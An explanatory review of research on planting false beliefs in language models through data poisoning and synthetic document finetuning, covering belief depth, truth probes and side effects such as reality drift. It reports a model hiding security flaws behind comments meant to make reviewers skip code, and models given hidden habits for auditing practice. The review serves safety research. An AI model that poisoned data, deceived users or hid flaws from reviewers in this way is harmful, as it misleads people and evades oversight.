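The second column counts problems and does not measure probability. The 72% means that a small, imperfect model followed the majority view on most problems, even though that view was false. It doesn't mean that the model exaggerated the majority view, because a model that matched the frequencies exactly would give the false answer a probability of 0.60 in the second row and favour it on every problem.

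Random errors can outnumber correct solutions in the corpus without receiving a proportionate share of the model's probability. Krestnikov paired each correct solution with one, two or four different errors in training an 86-million-weight model. With four errors, only 20% of the solutions were correct, but the model assigned the correct answer 36.1% of the probability. This gap was no smaller than with a single error.

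These results suggest that if a developer rewrote 80% of the sentences that state where the Louvre is to say Rome, the model would usually answer "Rome" to the direct question. But if the developer left untouched every document that mentions the river beside the museum or the nearest Métro station, the model would learn those facts as before, because every mention of them would still be the original version. Successfully changing a claim can therefore leave the model with knowledge that contradicts it. This is an inference from the frequency results, since Krestnikov did not test implied facts.

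Adding more false documents also has diminishing returns in a pretrained model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* finetuned Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The model accepted the facts 8% of the time after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Its pretraining corpus presumably contained many true documents on the same subjects, which a few hundred false ones may not outweigh.

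### How both versions can remain in one model

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models for the two sides of such a conflict. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that gave different universities or employers but otherwise agreed. They trained four existing models, including GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, further on these texts, and trained a second copy of each without the conflicting biographies.

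They then estimated what each model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew more certain at the same pace through most of the network. From layer 40 of 48, the copy trained on one version of each fact kept growing more certain, while the copy trained on two versions became less certain.

Pham and colleagues tested whether models that gave the answer from the second biography still contained the answer from the first. They identified the 30 attention heads, the separate units within attention modules, that contributed most to the first answer, and amplified their output fivefold. The models then switched to the first answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With real facts from an existing dataset, they switched in 48% to 78% of cases.

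This method amplifies only what the model has computed, so its results are good evidence that the losing answer was still there. Pham and colleagues found no general mechanism that settles conflicts. They suggest that different sets of heads retrieve the two versions and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, a model trained on a half-rewritten corpus could place the Louvre in Rome or in Paris depending on how the question is worded. The researchers created these conflicts by further training, so conflicts that arise during pretraining may work differently.

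### Style and reliability

Rewritten documents often differ from the originals in style or source, and a model can use such differences to choose between conflicting claims. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style, such as a newspaper report, gave one set of details, and five in another style, such as a novel, gave a conflicting set. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 63.9% of tests. It also favoured newspapers over social media in 60.7% of tests and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%.

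These preferences were modest and varied by type of fact. Newspapers beat novels 80.1% of the time on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. Newspapers still won 64.8% of the time when the researchers phrased the test sentences like a novel, so the style of the test sentences doesn't explain the result.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies without a named source mostly supported one group of newspapers. For others, the corpus contained only two biographies, one from each group. On these people, the model tended to favor the group that had agreed with the majority about the first set of people. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the preference disappeared.

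The same procedure could undo the preference for newspaper style. The preference vanished when newspapers and novels had equal support from other texts, and it reversed when novels had nine supporting texts for every one that supported the newspapers. A developer who rewrites a large part of a corpus in one style could therefore change both the facts and how much weight a model gives to that style. Li and colleagues ran this experiment only in finetuning, not in pretraining.

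Two earlier experiments found similar effects. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers finetuned models on descriptions of chatbots from two fictitious sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about every chatbot. Other training texts matched one source more often, and the models learned to give the answers of that more reliable source.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether what a model learns about the reliability of sources carries over to later training. They gave famous people random aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions alone. When it answered questions, it made more use of the new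 definitions with the first tag, although nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable.

The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least one billion weights. The researchers also could not explain why the model, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, did better on definitions with an entirely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained a one-layer model on texts that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to represent true and false statements differently, which helped it predict whether the next statement would be true. A partial rewrite could create a similar pattern if altered claims tend to appear together.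 The model could then learn to recognise altered documents instead of settling on one version of each claim.

Slocum and colleagues revised the invented documents in their finetuning experiments to make the people and institutions in them seem more or less credible, and found no strong effect on how firmly models adopted the false claim. Consistency between the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered more. Credibility probably mattered less in this setting because all of the documents supported the same claim, so a model gained little from learning which sources to follow. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, style or source was useful for prediction.

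Repetition can also outweigh credibility when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models, which favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. Prompts and training data affect a model in different ways, so the result supports the frequency findings only indirectly.

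### False claims in a small part of the pretraining data

The earlier experiments in this section used artificial corpora or already pretrained models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. In one experiment, 0.1% of the training data favoured false answers to a set of factual comparisons, such as which of two animals is heavier. After post-training, the models still favoured the false answers more often than models trained without the altered data, even when the questions were reworded.

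This result can be reconciled with the finding that models follow the majority, because the proportion that matters is probably the share of relevant documents rather than the share of the whole corpus. Although 99.9% of the data was unaltered, very little of it would have addressed the same comparisons. The 100 million altered tokens covered a narrow set of subjects, so they could easily have been most of the training data on those subjects.

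Post-training did not remove the effect, probably because its examples had little to do with these comparisons. In one published example, the post-trained 7-billion-weight model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and it gave an invented area for each state that fit the false claim. Zhang and colleagues tested only the altered comparisons, so their results do not show whether the model would give the same areas if asked about each state separately.

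## Teaching one false fact through thousands of documents

Weight edits usually change one statement, and most edited models failed to infer what follows from it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead puts many of the consequences into the training data. To teach a model that the Louvre is in Rome, a developer could train it on a Roman walking guide that starts at the museum, a city transport plan with a Louvre stop, and a magazine article about Parisians who fly to Italy to see the *Mona Lisa*.

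Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, adapted the method from two earlier alignment projects. They wanted to build test models with chosen false beliefs, replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors, and set traps for misaligned models. For these uses, a model must act on a claim, not just repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. A deep belief should affect related tasks (generality), survive challenges (robustness) and look like a true statement in the model's activations.

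### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. In one of these worlds, professional bakers use frozen butter and preheat their ovens to 450°F (232°C) for cakes instead of 350°F (177°C). The context also gives supporting evidence and consequences, so the developer decides what else is true, which reduces the problem of many possible worlds. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the developer can specify whether the length of Earth's year changes.

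A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises each draft. Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision made a very large difference. In June 2025 they discovered that a bug had withheld the universe context from the model that wrote the drafts, so the revision had been repairing inconsistencies that the bug caused. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

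The documents average about 500 tokens each, so a set of 40,000 contains about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, costs about $80 per claim.

Each document begins with the same short tag. The tag is left out of the training loss but stays in the model's input, so the model learns to produce this kind of document after the tag and is less likely to bring up the subject elsewhere. SDF can make a model overuse what it has learned. In one published example, a model trained on a false approval history for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding the tag and an equal number of ordinary web documents made such irrelevant mentions rarer but did not eliminate them.

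### Four grades of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data end.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
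| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days |

The last grade is a weak test of whether SDF can override old knowledge, because the model had no record of these events. The researchers also chose surprising events, so the false version was often more plausible to the unedited model. At least one entry in the published list, the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, really happened, so the list may give the true version of that event by mistake.

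The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. The first was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method designed to protect existing knowledge. They split each universe context into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to insert them.

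AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it stores a link between a subject and an object, and few of these claims have that form. An edit that stated only that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% did not connect the result to Kansas. A longer sentence made that connection, but its extra words also affected the activations that AlphaEdit uses as the key. Writing many versions of each sentence did not consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results below therefore show that it is unsuited to implanting a detailed story, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles simple facts.

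### Using the claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. They gave the model practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven. They asked about direct consequences, such as which heat precautions a commercial bakery needs, without mentioning the claim. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of guessed quantities. In their bakery example, the model had to estimate an equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and that depends on how hot bakers run them.

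Models with the best system prompt and models trained with SDF both used the false claims in most of these tests, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. SDF could affect quite distant subjects, such as when training on the inverse cube law changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The SDF documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. An edit to Baichuan, by contrast, had mostly failed to carry over between Chinese and English.

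Slocum and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and they discarded answers it found ambiguous. If 20 answers fitted the 450°F claim, 5 fitted 350°F and 75 were unclear, the reported rate would be 80%. For practical tasks, they told the judge to choose "ambiguous" whenever it was in doubt. For questions about consequences, the judge normally counted an answer that didn't mention the false claim as agreeing with the true one, so success on those questions is more convincing.

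Some apparent propagation could also be recall. One universe context describes a discovery that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience, the SDF model recommended them. It cited a 2018 discovery, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%, all of which are invented and appear in the universe context. The model applied the claim to a new decision, but it may have done so by recognising the subject and repeating what it had read.

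The published Fermi estimates have a similar weakness, because the final numbers do not show a consistent effect of the claim. A user asked how much tuition revenue graduate programmes in behavioural finance earn in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model cited the Fibonacci discovery and estimated $66 million. The model with the system prompt also cited the discovery, but it estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million estimate from the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the claim. The judge was scoring the reasoning in these answers.

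### Keeping the claim under challenge

A model that repeats a false claim only because of its prompt should drop the claim when asked for the truth. In one test, researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the Kansas system prompt correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the 24 claims, this instruction greatly weakened beliefs that came from a prompt but only slightly weakened those from SDF.

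The researchers also showed models a passage containing the false claim and asked them to identify the error. SDF models usually missed it unless the claim was egregious. When shown the Kansas passage, the SDF model raised a confused objection about when a six-week abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The model with the system prompt identified the false result and added that 59% had voted against the amendment.

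In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. SDF models usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude instead. At least in the published Kansas debate with the SDF model, this test was less severe than it sounds, because Claude never mentioned the real result. It argued that such a narrow margin could hardly have had immediate legal effects.

Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and made it think for up to 1,200 tokens using several methods, such as asking it to work through 30 steps or to imagine spending a full working day on the question. No method consistently reduced the rate of false answers, and the model reversed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace about cakes, it recalled that 350°F is common advice but still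 settled on 450°F. Beyond 1,200 tokens, the model began to repeat itself, so the experiment doesn't show what a model that can reason productively for much longer would do.

A model can hold on to an implanted claim without making its other knowledge consistent with it. When the researchers pointed out real-world facts that contradicted an implanted claim, SDF models often replied that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding" and found a vague way to accept both. This counts as a success on the benchmark because the model keeps the implanted claim, but it is a failure for a developer worried about contradictory knowledge, who needs the model to either revise the conflicting fact or give up the claim.

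SDF models adopted the true account much more often when the prompt included a simulated web search that returned it. But a search that returned the false account also misled the unedited model, to a comparable degree for most types of claim. Both results show how much models rely on apparent search results, so the switch back to the truth is not good evidence that an SDF model had retained knowledge of the true account.

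### A model that uses a law and calls it false

The clearest contradiction involves gravity. Newton's law gives the force between two masses as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant and r is the distance between them. The false universe context replaces r² with r³ and credits the new formula to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Doubling the distance then divides the force by eight instead of four.

This small change would greatly alter the planets' orbits. A planet of mass m moving at speed v in a circular orbit of radius r needs a force of mv²/r, so the time per orbit is proportional to r¹·⁵ under the inverse square law and r² under the inverse cube law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. If Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 5.2², or about 27, Earth years instead of 12. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight disturbance could send a planet spiralling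 into the Sun or away from it. No set of 40,000 documents could revise everything in pretraining that depends on the inverse square law.

After Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on such documents, it used the inverse cube formula to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both versions of gravity and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. Slocum and colleagues' model also used the false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

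This is almost the reverse of the failure in MQuAKE, where edited models could recall a new fact but didn't use it to answer longer questions. Here the model uses the new claim but rejects it when asked to criticize it. The change would have appeared successful if the test had contained only physics problems, and unsuccessful if it had contained only the request for criticism.

The request for criticism revealed that the text contained an error. But SDF models usually failed to find the error in more plausible claims even with the same hint, so the model must also have kept enough knowledge of real gravity to answer correctly. Both laws may remain in the weights, with the prompt determining which one the model uses, as Pham and colleagues suggested for their conflicting biographies. Neither SDF team tested this for gravity.

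The model may instead be pretending that the inverse cube law is true. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that the false claims were true. It gave the false answers to direct questions but often dropped them when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, it also dropped them more readily than SDF models when a false answer would cause real harm. The researchers do not report this difference for egregious claims such as the inverse cube law, so the comparison does not rule out pretence in that case.

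Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict between a model's actions and its judgments. They trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. When they then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments, although it almost always rejected the claim when it could compare the true and false accounts. The experiment shows that a model can act on a claim that it identifies as false when asked. It does not show that SDF was necessary, because putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect.

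### Plausibility as a limit

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly reports that SDF is less reliable for implausible claims. It also suggests that whether a belief stays consistent across contexts depends mostly on its content and less on whether it came from pretraining or SDF.

A developer can partly predict before training how well SDF will work on a claim. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the log probability of the false one. Across the 24 claims, this log probability explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

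Slocum and colleagues tested open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones accepted the false claims as readily as the smaller ones or more so. The largest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family they tested, accepted the claims especially strongly. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may be better at noticing contradictions. Training models beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article about SDF made no difference.

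### What truth probes detect

The behavioural tests cannot show whether a model represents an implanted claim as true. Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe fitted on general knowledge. After SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

The system prompts produced much the same result, even though models abandoned those claims under pressure. A standard probe therefore cannot distinguish lasting change from compliance with instructions. If a model represents "The Louvre is in Rome" as true while a prompt asserts it, the probe cannot be used to predict what the model will answer once the prompt is gone.

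The researchers then built a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 true claims that the model already knew. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could succeed by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

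The probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, so these still differed from real knowledge in some consistent way. It failed on all the events after the cutoff and on three of the five before it. For these most plausible claims, the method found no single direction in the activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from the truths.

A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. When the researchers broke the probe down into simpler features, some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things that are normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected their tone. This tone also affected behaviour. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often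 stated the implanted claim.

### Consistent and varied documents

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what makes SDF work. They started with poor drafts that contained inconsistencies, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the drafts agree with the universe context, or state the claim more directly, made the belief much stronger. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

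To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the universe context. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved performance on questions about its consequences. A developer who tested only the direct question would conclude that paraphrases were enough. The effect of variety may help explain why finetuning on single facts did so little in TRACK, although the models and procedures also differed.

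False answers typically became common after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept growing with more. For plausible claims, the researchers could repeat a smaller set of documents without weakening the belief. But for the claim about comments in code, which they class as egregious, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

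The size of the weight change mattered less. SDF worked much worse with a rank-one LoRA correction than with the usual rank of 64, but ten passes through the documents restored most of the effect. Rank alone is therefore unlikely to explain why rank-one edits failed in Hase and colleagues' artificial world. Those edits used a single sentence, while SDF trains on thousands of texts that spell out the claim's implications.

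### Documents that admit they are false

If a model learned from documents as a careful reader does, a warning that a text is false should keep it from accepting the text's claims. Slocum and colleagues tested this with different warnings and instructions.

| Addition to the training text | Effect |
|---|---|
| Statement that the document is synthetic and designed to instil a false belief | Weakened egregious claims only |
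| The same statement plus a list of the false details | Weakened egregious claims only |
| Label saying that the document is fake and comes from "Makebelievistan" | Weakened egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend that the claim is true, in a document | Blocked egregious claims and weakened others on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend that the claim is true, in the system prompt of a training chat | Blocked claims of every grade |

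When asked directly, the model could recognise from the warnings that the documents were false. It either did not use this ability during training or learned the claim despite it. Next-token prediction could explain this, because the warning takes up only a few tokens at the top, while the model is trained on hundreds of later tokens to predict text in which the claim is true. The instruction to pretend may work in chats because the model can learn to give the false answers only when it is playing a role. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the false answers disappeared.

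Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found the same effect, which they named in the title of their paper, *Negation Neglect*. They finetuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat it as true. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study, the models then predicted that Sheeran would easily beat an amateur who runs the distance in 12 seconds. They had therefore applied the false claim to a related question, although the documents had repeatedly denied it. With specific corrections added, such as the name of the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

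These results complicate the case for using SDF to revise knowledge, since the method seems to work partly because models don't critically evaluate their training documents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Negation Neglect* concludes that SDF works for surprising reasons and is therefore less likely to keep working in future models. A model that did evaluate its training documents critically might not learn the false claims in them, but it might also be better at revising related facts when a new claim was true.

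### Training on what follows from a claim

In SDF, a developer, or a model working from the developer's description, writes out the consequences of a claim. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024), the model being updated derives them itself. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from it.

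The method starts from a statement that the developer trusts. The model generates other statements that follow from it or conflict with it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A search then finds the most probable way to label all the statements true or false without a contradiction, and the researchers finetune the model on the result. Suppose the trusted statement is "The Louvre is in Rome", and the model generates "The Louvre is in Italy" and "The Louvre is in France". The model may initially give the France statement a probability of 0.95, but that statement contradicts the trusted one, so the search labels it false and labels the Italy statement true.

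This adds a comparison between facts, which ordinary next-token prediction lacks. Akyürek and colleagues report better accuracy on several datasets, including MQuAKE. But the method can repair only the consequences that the model generates, and it depends on the model identifying which statements conflict. If the model never generates a statement about the Paris Métro station, the old link to the museum will remain. If it wrongly infers that the Eiffel Tower must also be in Rome, the finetuning will teach that error.

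### One model for any false fact

Standard SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger try to train one model to treat any statement in a special section of its prompt as its own knowledge, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, with 200 to 500 documents for each. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that had a claim in the special section, followed by a document in which that claim was true. As with the tag in standard SDF, the loss covered only the document. The training data also included true claims, so that the special section would not become a sign of falsehood. Other examples were ordinary questions with no claim or an irrelevant one. The researchers then tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

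An answer counted as a success only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, but the success rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets.

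On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model came close to models that had each undergone standard SDF on a single claim. It had seen no documents about the test claims, so it had to derive or invent their consequences from the statement in the prompt. In published examples it also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. The result helps address the worry that models in Slocum and colleagues' tests may have recalled consequences from their training documents. But earlier experiments had shown that models handle consequences better when the new fact is in the prompt, so the result does not show that SDF teaches the same inferences when the claim is only in the weights.

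This method had more difficulty implanting events after the cutoff, although these were the easiest for standard SDF. The model had no other knowledge of them, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. It was also easier to persuade to abandon a claim than the standard SDF models were. To try to stop it from citing the prompt, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding chosen outputs. This raised the success rate, but the reward closely resembled the researchers' main measure of belief, so a higher score could mean that the model had learned to hide its source.

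To check this, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into words the model is likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the lens output while the model answered. For the original model, the count was high when the prompt asserted something false. After prompt-conditioned SDF, the count for a false claim in the special section was about as low as for a true one, and reinforcement learning did not raise it. Standard SDF models showed a similarly low count for the claim they had trained on, but still showed a higher count for other false claims.

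The lens detects signs of disbelief in one claim at a time, so it cannot show whether the model's other knowledge has changed to fit that claim. Prompt-conditioned SDF also leaves each original fact in the weights. If a developer put "The Louvre is in Rome" in the special section, the model might plan a trip to Rome to see the museum, but without that line it would presumably still send visitors to Paris.

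## What false documents do to unrelated knowledge and preferences

Training a model on 40,000 documents that place the Louvre in Rome also teaches it, more generally, to predict text that presents falsehoods as fact and often cites invented people and institutions as support. This might change what the model says about subjects the documents never mention, such as Hogwarts or penicillin. Any such change would be damage, because the museum's location implies nothing about those subjects.

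### Reality drift

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) looked for this damage using documents from AuditBench. AuditBench is a collection of models that researchers trained to have hidden habits so that others could practise detecting them. The documents describe a fictional company, Nexus Research, and its AI assistant, PRISM-4. One document is a letter from the company's billing department to Stanford University about a disputed $12,750 invoice. Each of four sets has about 40,000 documents and gives PRISM-4 a different habit, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals.

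The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, both already post-trained, on one set at a time. The main experiment omitted SDF's usual safeguards, the tag and the ordinary web documents that Slocum and colleagues included in their recipe.

Nutter and colleagues then tested 146 names other than the company and its assistant. Fifty were real (Marie Curie, penicillin), 49 came from well-known fiction (Harry Potter, the Death Star), and 47 were inventions of their own (Orrenhaus Labs, Fostinel Serum) that matched nothing in a web search. The main test is a cloze question, which leaves the last word for the model to fill in. After "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is", they calculated

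b = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")),

with an adjustment for the length of each answer, and averaged b over seven wordings and several system prompts. Subtracting the average for made-up names from the average for real ones gives a gap, and reality drift is the part of that gap that a model loses through training.

After SDF, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in the film *Blade Runner*. The gap between real and made-up names fell by 56 points, from 87.4 to 31.4. Llama's gap fell by almost as much, from 78.0 to 22.6.

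A small part of this change could be reasonable. A model that learns of an AI company it had never heard of might rationally suspect that there are others, and so become less sure that Orrenhaus Labs is invented. That reasoning doesn't justify the change for Harry Potter, whom the model already knew as a character in a novel.

However, the cloze scores exaggerate the drift for famous fiction. They compare only the two answers, which together often had less than 5% of the probability. Nutter and colleagues also sampled written replies and had another model judge whether each one treated the thing as real. Among replies that took a position, Qwen treated 30% of fictional things as real after SDF, compared with 53% on the cloze test and about 1% in its replies before training. For made-up names the two methods nearly agreed, at 58% and 60%. The drift is therefore also large in written replies,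 but larger for unfamiliar names than for famous characters.

The cloze test suggested that the model had become too ready to accept claims, but truth probes suggested that it had mostly become less sure of what exists. The researchers fitted the probes to the unmodified model on 1,600 ordinary statements, then applied them to sentences such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". On Qwen, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 30.0 points to 9.7. Most of the fall came from real things, whose average probability dropped from 76% to 60%, while that of made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

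### Preferences that lose their strength

SDF also affected a property that has nothing to do with facts. Nutter and colleagues had models choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 items. From 12,500 choices they estimated a utility μ for each item, a number that represents how much the model favours it, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√2),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they call μ-decisiveness, is the mean of

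|2P(x preferred to y) − 1|

over all 124,750 possible pairs. A pair on which the model is split evenly contributes 0, and one on which it chooses the same item 90% of the time contributes 0.8.

After SDF, Qwen3-14B's score (multiplied by 100) fell from 65.3 to 33.4. If the model were equally decisive about every pair, it would have gone from choosing its favourite 83% of the time to 67%. Llama's score fell from 84.8 to 41.6.

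A low score can mean that a model has become indifferent or that it contradicts itself. If a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of utilities can fit all three choices, and the best estimate gives the drinks equal utility. The score alone cannot distinguish between indifference and contradiction, though the researchers treat it as a measure of preference coherence.

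Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) introduced the measure to this research in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal report on two to three weeks of work. They tested many models that researchers had deliberately given unusual traits, and almost all had lost preference coherence. Their MMLU scores mostly held up, so a developer who ran only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

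False documents cannot be the whole cause, because some of these models had never been through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). One group had learned to play characters such as a poet, and another had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful examples from a narrow domain.

The AuditBench models also brought up their training documents unprompted. The Qwen versions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 texts. When Tan and colleagues asked one model what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, it named PRISM-4's habit of praising people. A judge reviewed a sample of 300 mentions of PRISM-4 or Nexus and found that 41% had no connection to the prompt.

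One commenter on the report accepted that the preference scores might reflect something real but considered the other evidence of damage weak, since, for example, a model trained to be poetic would naturally follow strict formatting instructions less well. This objection doesn't apply to the results from Nutter and colleagues, because no one trained those models to doubt that real things exist.

### Learning the change on an earlier version of the model

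Nutter and colleagues suspected that SDF interferes with what a model learned in post-training. Their remedy, grafting, keeps the two apart. They train on the synthetic documents starting from the pretrained model, record the resulting change in the weights, Δ, and add it to the post-trained model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

Here θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after post-training. The right-hand side shows the reasoning behind the method. It starts with the pretrained weights, adds the changes from training on the documents, then adds the changes from post-training. The sum equals the weights of a model trained on the documents first and post-trained afterwards, provided that post-training would have made the same changes with or without the documents.

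The table gives averages over the four habits. To measure expressed behaviour, a judge scored whether the model showed the habit in its answers to 200 prompts.

| Measure | Unmodified | SDF after post-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | |
| Belief that Nexus and PRISM-4 are real | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up names | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Gap between real and fictional names | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
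| Preference decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Expressed behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
| Belief that Nexus and PRISM-4 are real | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Gap between real and made-up names | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Gap between real and fictional names | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Preference decisiveness | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Expressed behaviour | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

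Belief in the company was just as strong in the grafted models, and they lost much less of everything else. They also showed the habit less, especially Llama, whose behaviour score rose by 15 points instead of 47. Weaker changes to a model usually do less damage, so the graft's advantage on Llama may be partly due to the weaker habit.

A test with false facts mostly removes this doubt. The researchers implanted five claims from Mayne and colleagues' study in Qwen3-14B, such as that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. Ordinary SDF produced stronger belief than grafting, so they also tested earlier versions from the same SDF runs, taken when belief had reached the graft's level. Average belief scores were then 84.2 for SDF and 81.8 for grafting. At these similar levels of belief, the gap between real and made-up names was 60.3 after SDF and 80.5 after grafting, and preference decisiveness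 was 33.1 and 60.1. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.1% in the unmodified model to 37.0% after SDF and 57.9% after grafting.

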